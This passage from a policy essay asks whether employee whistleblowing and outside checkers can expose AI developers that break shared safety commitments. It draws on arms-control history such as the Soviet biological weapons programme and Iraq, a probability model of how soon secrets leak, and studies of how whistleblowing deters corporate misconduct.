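It also helps to know when someone made an accusation. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei, who both compiled memos about Altman while at OpenAI, later founded AI companies. All three might now gain from Altman's embarrassment. But Sutskever wrote for OpenAI's board before he had another company to promote. Nolan cites a report that Murati told staff in 2023, also before she had a competing business, that she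 was not comfortable with Altman leading them to human-level AI.

Several witnesses, like several recruits, may be repeating the same story. McCauley sat on the board that received Sutskever's memo, so her distrust of Altman may rest partly on Sutskever's. Murati's check with Kwon is stronger evidence because she compared what two people had told her about the same decision.

Insiders are more believable when they risk their own money to make an accusation, as Kokotajlo did with nearly $2 million of equity, but a rival can make up the loss. If a researcher gives up $2 million in shares and her new employer grants her $3 million, she has not lost money. People judging her accusation should therefore ask about her new contract as well as her old one.

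Finally, a neutral recipient can check the claim before anyone publishes it. Former OpenAI staff tried this route less than two weeks after the brief, when a group including former employees published an open letter against the restructuring, which Fortune describes as an appeal to California's attorney general. That office had just declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying it did not see how his action served the public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said its nonprofit would keep control. Officials in those states were already examining the plan, so the letter may not have changed their minds, but the officials could act on the concern without helping xAI.

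An outside evaluator can do the same for a skipped test. Suppose an evaluator investigates all 28 accusations in the example, confirms 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. It would confirm about 11 true accusations and one false one, so a confirmed accusation would be about 93% likely to be true.

### Can rivals pay for useful scrutiny?

Someone has to pay for investigations, and few besides rivals have both the money and the motive. Musk's lawsuit made former executives answer questions under oath about a safety review, which no shared commitment could have done. In the same example, employees would have exposed only 6 of the 20 breaches without a rival. If a checker can remove most of the false accusations, a rival acting in its own interest could nearly double the number of breaches that come to light.

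The trial also shows why a rival's lawsuit would often reveal little about whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments. Musk's legal claim was about a charity's money, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The court heard safety evidence only where it helped show that Altman was untrustworthy, and most of that evidence was several years old. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI, learned almost nothing in court about whether OpenAI was keeping them.

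A rival also has no reason to pay for scrutiny of itself. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok. His claim is unproven, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, is very unlikely to fund the lawsuit.

Lawsuits, however, expose the accuser to questions. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had trained Grok on the outputs of other companies' models, he answered "Partly", according to Financial Express' *We could all die as a result of AI*. That risk may deter some false accusers, but it may also deter truthful ones. If two developers had both skipped tests, each would have good reason not to start a case that opened its own records, even though a breach by both is what other developers most need to hear about.

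The money would be better spent on an evaluator that developers fund jointly, without any say over whom it investigates or what it publishes. Each developer would then pay for scrutiny of itself as well as its rivals. A company that only wanted accusations to use against rivals would probably refuse to contribute.

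## Did arms control treaties rely on scientists and citizens to report violations?

No major arms control treaty has required scientists or citizens to report violations. States that sign these treaties, like AI developers that make shared commitments, give something up on the understanding that their rivals will do the same, but they cannot see inside one another's laboratories. In the 1950s a few American researchers proposed that treaties should oblige citizens to report their own governments. The idea later became known as societal verification, which means relying on scientists and citizens as well as official inspectors to report violations. Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes without such a duty, but usually after many years of work.

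### Inspection by the people

Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum on the idea for the RAND Corporation in 1956. RAND's *Psychological inspection* explains that inspectors would look for violations in people instead of places. According to Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, Bohn wanted every government that signed a treaty to make it a crime to break the agreement or to hide a violation from the international inspectors. Each government would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would be a major violation. The publicity rule was useful because inspectors could check compliance with it without having to find a hidden weapon.

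The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included a similar duty in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a much stronger United Nations. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would arrange rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families, and no state could punish them, even indirectly. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information was wrong.

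In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958), an industrial engineer at Columbia University, worked out how a system for reporting violations might run. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. A secret programme would therefore need thousands of people, and one defector could reveal it. Under Melman's proposal, inspectors would get radio and television time to explain which activities were suspicious, and would post themselves test letters from all over the country to check whether the government was intercepting reports.

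The same book describes two secret arms programmes that continued even though many people were involved. Germany rearmed illegally in the 1920s, and a Jewish underground army in Palestine made weapons under British rule. The underground army's leaders knew of no proven British agent in their ranks. Many Germans opposed their government's rearmament, but the public tended to see helping the foreign inspectors as betrayal. A large workforce makes exposure likely only if some of its members want the programme to stop and can bring themselves to report it.

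In March 1958, the sociologist William Evan organised a poll in six countries for Melman's book on whether people would tell an international inspectorate if they knew that someone in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan, and was 80% in the United States. Among scientists and engineers it was 84%, compared with 69% among everyone else.

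Rotblat later relied on that gap to call scientists the key group, but it is based on only 51 scientists and engineers across all six countries. If most of them were American, they should be compared with the American figure of 80%, and the gap almost disappears. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, also objects that respondents may not have realised that "someone" could mean their own government. Evan himself warned that answers to an unfamiliar, hypothetical question might not predict behaviour. The corporate surveys support his caution, because what employees say they would report differs from what they do report.

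### Rotblat's legal duty

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, revived the idea of citizen reporting after the Cold War, when abolishing nuclear weapons seemed more realistic. He argued that inspections that are 90% to 95% effective are good enough for most weapons but not for nuclear weapons, because a state with even a few hidden warheads could blackmail a disarmed world. He thought citizens would therefore have to help find violations that inspectors missed.

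He wanted the treaty to require every member state to make reporting violations a right and a duty under its own law, so that telling an international body about a secret weapon would no longer be treason. Organisations of scientists would also keep a register of specialists and note when one changed jobs or stopped publishing. He thought people would need to feel loyalty to mankind as an extension of loyalty to their country.

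Rotblat disagreed with the earlier writers about how to treat informants. He doubted the value of cash rewards, which could encourage false reports, and he would have ignored anonymous reports. Bohn had proposed telephone offices where people could report anonymously even if the government was tapping the lines. Ignoring anonymous reports would have kept out hoaxes, but it would also have excluded people too frightened to give their names, as many in a police state would be.

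### What the treaties used instead

In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to make whole populations inspectors. Khrushchev replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Nobody made him follow through, and by 1971 Portnoy found that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea.

Secrecy laws were one obstacle, since both superpowers severely punished people who revealed national security information. Portnoy doubted that adding a duty to report would change much, arguing that people who receive contradictory orders from their government usually do nothing.

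The main treaties relied on officials to report violations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check them. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* counts 172 states without nuclear weapons that had accepted comprehensive inspection agreements, and 124 that had accepted more intrusive ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. CISSM (2013), a set of slides from a security research centre at the University of Maryland, records that American and Soviet negotiators deleted the verification provisions from the British draft.

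The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes some use of insiders. Its inspectors have an explicit right to interview staff at the sites they visit, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers* describes a draft Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, backed by campaigners for nuclear abolition, that would go further by protecting people who report violations and giving them a right of asylum. States have not adopted it.

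### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

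In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a visit to Britain. He told The Spectator (1993) that he was disgusted by the work and wanted to help stop it. The treaty had been in force for more than 14 years, and the network employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. By Melman's reasoning, one of them should have reported the program much sooner.

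The CISSM slides help explain why nobody did. Each institute had one cover story for the public, that it did civilian work, and another for most people with some inside knowledge, that it was developing defences against germs. Only a third group knew that the purpose was attack. At Vector, a virus institute, that group had 30 members out of a staff of 4,200. Many others probably guessed, since Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for.

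Even scientists who guessed what their work was for might not have known that it was forbidden. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the convention, and when Pravda reported that it had entered into force, the paper did not print the articles that contained the ban. Pasechnik said that for a long time he had not known his work violated the convention, according to The Guardian (2001). Scientists at the military institutes did know about it, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB occasionally gave briefings on this threat but never produced evidence.

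Pasechnik's disclosure did not end the programme. Britain and the United States kept it quiet until 14 May 1990, when their ambassadors protested privately in Moscow. They avoided public discussion partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses the notes of the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to show that in August he assured his American counterpart that his country had no biological weapons. British and American experts visited some of the institutes in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research* reports that research and production continued after the defection.

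Russia admitted violating the Biological Weapons Convention in a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992, more than 17 years after the convention took effect. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected that autumn and gave American officials what he calls their first comprehensive account. In *Biohazard*, he writes that most of what he told them never became public. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who consider the situation since then "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because Russia may have kept part of the programme.

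Chas (2022) concludes that the full extent of the programme emerged only because two high-placed insiders defected. This is the strongest evidence for societal verification, since satellites and diplomats had failed to establish this for more than a decade. But the admission came three years after the first defection, and the delay had little to do with a shortage of witnesses, since two governments had the information and chose to press the matter slowly.

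### Secrets that broke no treaty

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona and secretly photographed it. The Sunday Times published his story in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome and kidnapped him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than half of that time in solitary confinement.

Vanunu's photographs persuaded outside experts that Israel had far more warheads than they had thought, but Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no state could accuse it of a violation. An AI employee who reveals a dangerous but permitted training run would be in a similar position.

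Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a Soviet chemical weapons institute, published articles in 1991 and 1992 revealing that the state had developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and dropped the case in 1994. The ban took effect only in 1997, so he too revealed work that no treaty in force prohibited. His main article appeared in September 1992, when negotiators had nearly settled the treaty's text, and the final lists of chemicals for routine monitoring omitted the Novichok agents. Member states added them in 2019, after one was used in a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England.

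### Interviews in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors. Iraq denied ever having an offensive biological programme until July 1995, when inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs with biological agents, and handed over a huge number of documents. As at Volkswagen, the insider contributed most when outsiders already had evidence. Kamel returned home in February 1996, and Saddam's men killed him within days.

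Rotblat argued in 1993 that even someone in Saddam's Iraq could report a violation if the country joined a treaty and had to accept international monitoring offices. In November 2002 the Security Council went further, allowing a new team of inspectors to interview Iraqis without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. By 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the American-led invasion, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had agreed on the inspectors' terms.

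Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles left. Kamel had told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, and scientists who denied having any in 2003 were mostly telling the truth. Governments that suspected Iraq could attribute every denial to fear, so interviews could hardly have dispelled their suspicions, even though they could have confirmed them. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, had described mobile germ laboratories that did not exist. American officials used his story to argue for war, and he later admitted inventing it.

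| Programme | When the ban took effect | First major insider disclosure | Time from ban to disclosure | What happened to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | October 1989 | 14 years 7 months | Settled in Britain |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | No ban applied | October 1986 | – | Kidnapped and imprisoned |
| Soviet and Russian nerve agents | April 1997 | 1991 | Disclosed before the ban | Arrested; case dropped |
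| Iraqi biological weapons | April 1991 | August 1995 | 4 years 4 months | Returned home and killed |

Only two of the four cases involved a ban already in force, which is too few to support an average. A programme that no insider exposed would not appear in the table.

### Pledges and oaths

Scientists have also tried to bind themselves with oaths and pledges. Rotblat suggested a voluntary oath for scientists, like the one doctors take, in his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture. A decade earlier, thousands of American academics had signed a pledge to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The programme still funded university research, because plenty of others were willing to take the money.

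No study appears to have shown that such pledges change what scientists do. An effect would be hard to show because most people who sign already object to the work. One discouraging example is Alibek, who trained as a doctor in the Soviet Union, where medical graduates swore an oath, and then spent 17 years in Biopreparat.

Conscience does matter to those who speak out. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from 1970 onwards. But everyone in the sample had spoken out, so it cannot show how many people with equally strong consciences kept quiet. Most pledges also cover only the signer's own work. A researcher who promises not to build a weapon has not promised to report a colleague who builds one, though a promise to report is the one that would help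 a treaty partner.

### Proposals for AI agreements

Researchers designing ways to check compliance with international AI agreements have returned to these ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year, but expects an AI system that could inspect secret data and report only a non-sensitive result to take one to four years. Whistleblowers would have asylum guarantees and reporting channels that could withstand intense state surveillance, and inspectors would interview staff in neutral places.

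These ratings measure how soon someone could set up a programme, not how often it would catch a violation. An office could open within a year and receive no useful reports for fourteen years.

The proposals vary in how much they depend on insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six independent layers of checks, so that others remain if one fails. Most layers need several tools, such as one to find undeclared data centres and another to check what the declared ones are doing. A whistleblower programme could be a layer on its own, because an employee might know about any kind of violation. The layer that relies on security features inside AI chips would provide far more detailed information, but hackers have repeatedly defeated such features.

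*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives insiders a smaller role. It estimates that of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, investigators can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Whistleblower programmes would help find any of those chips in data centres that a state had deliberately hidden.

Insiders matter more when the banned activity needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers bans on certain kinds of research, which a small team might do on ordinary equipment. It proposes interviews with high-risk researchers, possibly with the approval of an international judge, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Investigators might also find written evidence, because researchers need to record their ideas and experiments.

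*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would protect people who report secret training runs, diverted chips or banned research, because people working on a secret project may themselves fear what they are building. Pasechnik's disgust with his work supports this, but he ran his institute for about 14 years before leaving. The draft also expects the United States and China to keep checking each other through their own intelligence services.

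Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that, like the SEC, would accept anonymous tips and pay informants a share of any penalty. They also suggest special visas for foreign informants and witness protection for those in danger, since 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample had received death threats. At least two-thirds of the sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is encouraging, but the wrongdoing may have begun long before they discovered it, and the figure includes internal reports that managers could ignore.

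### Countries and companies

An AI employee risks much less than Vanunu or Kamel did. A company can fire and sue her, but it cannot kidnap her, and she does not need asylum to escape it. Disclosures should therefore come sooner than they did from Biopreparat. This advantage would shrink if a government took over and classified a developer's most advanced work, because an employee who revealed a broken commitment could then go to prison.

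Melman's argument from numbers applies poorly to AI developers. It assumed tens of thousands of workers making missile parts, whereas perhaps 10 to 30 people at a developer would know the size and purpose of a hidden training run, similar to the 30 at Vector who knew its real purpose. Ordinary citizens could contribute even less. In 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms control official, imagined people detecting treaty violations with sensors in their phones (Bansak 2012). A neighbour might notice a new data centre that way, but a phone could not distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

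AI staff have one advantage over most Biopreparat scientists because they can read what their employer promised. A developer could keep them ignorant only by making no public promise.

Loyalty to a company is usually weaker than loyalty to a country, and researchers often move between rival developers without being seen as traitors. But the belief that rivals are worse can have an effect similar to national loyalty. Coxon described that belief at Anthropic, and Soviet scientists were told that they were only matching the Americans. Managers who wanted to break a shared limit could tell their staff that a rival had already broken it. Staff could not easily check this, and those who believed it might see the breach as self-defence. Evidence that the rival was keeping its promise, which METR's staff interviews might provide, would therefore be useful to the company's own staff as well as to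 its competitors.

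## Can the risk of disclosure deter a breach, or does disclosure come too late?

Melman reasoned that a secret missile programme would need thousands of workers, any one of whom could give it away. A developer considering a breach can do a similar calculation about its own staff, based on how many people know, how readily they talk, how long the secret has to last, and what the company would lose if it came out.

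### A simple model

Suppose a company expects to gain an amount G from a breach, and to lose an amount L if outsiders learn of it in time to respond. Let P be the chance that they do. If the company cares only about these sums, the risk of disclosure will deter it when

P × L > G

For example, if a breach is worth $100 million and has a 20% chance of exposure, the loss would have to exceed $500 million.

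The chance of exposure depends on the witnesses. Suppose n people know about the breach, and each discloses it at a rate of h a year, whatever the others do. If h is 2%, one witness has a 98% chance of staying silent for a year. The chance that 50 witnesses all stay silent is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that somebody talks. A standard formula gives almost the same answer and works for any length of time T, measured in years:

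P = 1 − e^(−nhT)

The constant e is about 2.718. The product nhT is the number of disclosures to expect in that time, and e^(−nhT) is the chance that there are none. With 50 witnesses, each disclosing at a rate of 2% a year, the chance of exposure is about 22% in three months and 63% in a year. With five witnesses, the chances are about 2.5% and 9.5%. All the inputs to this example, including the 2% rate, are invented.

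Someone has to check a disclosure and act on it before it can stop a breach. According to the dates in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 12 weeks from start to publication, even with the company's cooperation. Checking one test log would be much quicker than measuring a whole company's progress, but an official who starts with no access could take longer. If outsiders need two months, a disclosure is in time only if it comes at least two months before the developer benefits from the breach, so the T in the formula shrinks by two months.

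| Witnesses | Time until the breach pays off | Chance that somebody talks by then | Chance that somebody talks two months before | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 months | 22% | 8% | 12.5 |
| 50 | 1 year | 63% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3 months | 2.5% | 0.8% | 120 |
| 5 | 1 year | 9.5% | 8% | 12.5 |

The response time hardly changes the loss needed to deter a year-long breach with 50 witnesses, but it triples the loss needed for a three-month breach with five. If a breach pays off in less than two months, disclosure comes too late to deter it, however large the loss.

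A company can still suffer when exposure comes too late to undo the breach. Volkswagen had been selling the offending cars for years before it paid its $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Witnesses also have much longer to expose a breach if they don't have to do it in time to stop it. If each of five witnesses has a 2% chance of disclosing the breach each year, there is a 39% chance that at least one will do so within five years, provided they can still prove it. The prospect of late exposure can therefore deter a short breach if the eventual loss is large and the managers care about what happens in five years.

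### Where the model misleads

Witnesses at an AI developer, like witnesses to fraud, would not decide independently, so they would often stay silent together. If nobody ever talks in half of all companies, and each witness in the other half talks at a rate of 4% a year, the average rate is still 2%. But the chance that 50 witnesses expose a breach within a year is 43%, compared with 63% if every witness independently talked at a rate of 2%. One witness speaking can also encourage others by lowering their risk, but this probably does more to confirm a disclosure than to produce one.

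The company also chooses who knows about the breach. If exposure would cost ten times what the breach is worth, a company will still go ahead as long as it can keep the chance of exposure below 10%. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of disclosing the breach in a year, the company can stay below 10% for a year by telling no more than five people. A heavier penalty might therefore lead it to tell fewer people without preventing the breach. Managers can also choose people with a lot of unvested equity, whose chance of disclosing may be well below 2%.

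Some breaches need more than five people, though AI agents may reduce the number. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs by themselves, but in only 35% of attempts to launch them. On those figures, a company could hide a training run from some of the staff who would normally monitor it, but would still need engineers to launch it.

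The loss from being caught breaking a voluntary promise may be too small to matter. If launching three weeks early is worth $100 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter even a company that was certain to be caught.

Investors can impose much larger losses. *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences* found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around an employee's public allegation of financial misconduct. The average fall was 7.3% when the employee alleged that the company had manipulated its earnings. For a company worth $500 billion, a 2.8% fall is a loss of $14 billion. But such allegations give investors a reason to doubt the company's profits, and a skipped safety test usually does not.

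Rivals could impose a bigger loss by abandoning the promise too. That would hurt a company that valued their restraint, but not one that expected to win an open race.

Finally, the model treats the company as one person. A manager whose career depends on a launch date gains as soon as the AI system ships, and may have left by the time the company faces the consequences. A fine on the company might not affect him, but the prospect of dismissal or prison would.

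### How often do people give away secrets?

All of these results depend on the invented 2%, and researchers have hardly tried to measure the real figure. In the best-known attempt, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing could not have stayed secret. For groups of a few thousand people or fewer, his formula is practically the same as the one above.

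Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and used that to calculate a rate per person.

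| Secret | People involved (Grimes's upper figure) | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Even the FBI rate is about 80 times lower than 2%, and it would give 50 witnesses a 1.2% chance of exposing a breach within a year. Grimes calculates that at the PRISM rate, 125 people could keep a secret for a century with no more than a 5% chance of a leak. If these rates were right, developers would have almost no reason to fear that their staff would expose a breach.

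Grimes's estimates of each person's yearly chance of exposing a secret are almost certainly too low, because he chose assumptions that favored the conspiracy theorists. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees, though most of them would not have known about PRISM, and all the FBI's forensic staff. If only 30 people had known about the FBI's unsound tests, the rate would be about 0.4% per person per year. At that rate, 50 witnesses would have an 18% chance of exposing a breach within a year.

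The Volkswagen case gives a similar rate. If the 40 or so employees who deleted files had all known about the cheating for nine years, one disclosure in 360 person-years would be about 0.3% per person per year. Some must have learned of it later, so the true rate may have been higher. But the one who spoke did so when regulators were already close to discovering the cheating.

Another bias pushes the estimates up. Like the fraud counts, Grimes's sample includes only secrets that came out, and he acknowledged that this might make the rate look too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same objection and discusses the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy for only a short time. A plot exposed after it has achieved its purpose has still succeeded for the plotters. The same is true of a developer that breaks a promise to gain a few months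 on its rivals and is exposed only after it has gained them.

Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that Grimes had used a changing number of conspirators in a formula that works only when the number is constant. As a result, some of his graphs showed the chance of exposure falling as the conspirators died, even though a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main conclusions still held because they assumed a constant number of conspirators, and he used the corrected formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

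The correction did not address a more serious objection from another reader, Martin Robbins, that three cases cannot support a general rate when one gives a rate more than 50 times higher than the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but a developer's managers could reasonably believe almost any rate between a few per million and a few per cent, and their behaviour will depend on which one they believe.

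### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Studies of companies and banks show that the risk of disclosure does deter misconduct, at least where the conduct is illegal. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* compares companies that had faced whistleblower allegations with similar companies that had not. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, the sample was 317 public companies whose employees filed retaliation complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 2003 and 2010. After the allegations, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than the others. The improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation.

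Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, is that a complaint warns managers that regulators may look at them more closely. The study therefore shows how managers behave once they know that somebody has talked, but offers much less evidence about managers who only fear that somebody might. Some of the improvement could have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when a company is at its worst. The sample leaves out whistleblowers who never complained of retaliation. POGO notes that the results appear to contradict earlier studies.

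There is some evidence that the fear of disclosure is enough to deter misconduct. Accounting researchers have found that fraud fell at firms where the risk of whistleblowing rose suddenly because employees gained legal protection they had previously lacked. Managers at these firms were responding to a higher risk of being exposed, as the model describes.

Rewards should deter breaches by making witnesses more willing to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that the SEC awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by employees was about three times as large in healthcare, where rewards are common, as in other industries. If a reward tripled the disclosure rate in the model from 2% to 6%, the chance that at least one of five witnesses would expose a breach within a year would rise from 9.5% to 26%.

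Rewards for reporting broken safety commitments would be small even where the commitments are legally binding. If California paid whistleblowers the SEC's top rate of 30%, an employee could earn at most $300,000 for reporting one violation of a safety framework, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked.

The best evidence that people respond to the mere risk of exposure comes from banking. In early 2008, news broke that somebody had leaked customer data from a bank in a tax haven. *Examining the deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022) identifies the bank as LGT Bank in Liechtenstein. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2021) found that the market value of other banks known to help with tax evasion fell sharply, and that the banks most involved lost the most. In the working-paper version, they report that banks with no known ties to tax evasion lost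 nothing.

The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* considers whether bad publicity about tax evasion could explain the fall in share prices, but finds that other media events on the subject had no similar effect. Customers also reacted. The Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* reports that deposits in tax havens around the world fell by more than 10% compared with deposits in other countries. Most of the customers who moved their money had no connection to LGT, but they had learned that a bank employee could expose them.

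Later leaks had similar but smaller effects, probably because investors and customers already knew that leaks could happen. No insider has yet proved that a frontier developer secretly broke a shared commitment, so managers may think the risk is low. If the pattern from banking holds, the first proven case would frighten other developers much more than the second or third.

The effect on AI developers is likely to be weaker. Tax evasion is a crime, and a customer can easily escape the risk by moving his money, whereas a developer that keeps its promise may lose ground to rivals. Every other developer would also learn from the first proven breach that somebody had been cheating. Some might conclude that they were more likely to be caught, and others that they had been foolish to keep their own promises.

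### How much changes while a breach stays hidden

METR measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. On its original chart, the length of these tasks doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR updated the measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

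The speed of the trend looks more reliable than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The table sets some of the delays from earlier cases against a doubling time of four months.

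| Delay | Length | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | 1.1 times |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, start to publication | 12 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Theranos, first article to federal sanctions | 9 months | 4.8 times |
| Median workplace fraud before detection | 12 months | 8 times |
| Shortest time from internal warning to publication in the four corporate cases | About 2 years | 64 times |

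The table probably exaggerates how much changes in practice, because a model that can handle tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real research than on benchmarks. He calculates that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

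OpenAI's figures still show rapid change. Its agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. Even if task lengths actually doubled only every eight months, they would grow eightfold during a two-year delay.

New models also appear quickly enough to make old evidence outdated. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, about three months after GPT-6 Astra. An employee who took three months to reveal that OpenAI had skipped a test of GPT-6 Astra would be describing a model the company had already superseded.

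Faster AI progress weakens deterrence in two ways. First, a breach needs less time to succeed. If a secret project that took three months now takes six weeks, the chance that at least one of 50 witnesses talks before it ends falls from 22% to about 11%, and outsiders who need two months to respond will be too late even if someone talks on the first day. Second, a breach becomes more valuable, because a three-month lead represents more progress than it used to.

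METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's preferred index of benchmarks, Infobae reports. This suggests how large these effects could be. By that measure, a three-month lead now represents nearly as large a gap in capability as a six-month lead did a year and a half ago. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

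Outsiders may also underestimate the pace of progress, because some of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic has not released. The company's report on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed. A company's staff can therefore see how much a breach would be worth before regulators or smaller rivals can.

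### Which breaches can disclosure deter?

The next table applies the model to four breaches. The witness counts are rough guesses at how many people would know enough to recognise each breach. As before, each witness discloses at the invented rate of 2% a year, and outsiders need two months to respond.

| Breach | Witnesses | Time until it pays off | Chance of disclosure in time | Chance of disclosure within five years |
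|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring switched off to finish a training run sooner | 5 | 9 days | 0% | 39% |
| Skipped test, to launch earlier | 10 | 3 weeks | 0% | 63% |
| Hidden training run | 20 | 6 months | 12% | 86% |
| Shortened tests at every release | 10 | 2 years | 31% | 63% |

If the rate is 0.4% instead of 2%, the chance of exposing the hidden training run in time falls from 12% to 3%, and the chance of exposing it within five years falls from 86% to 33%.

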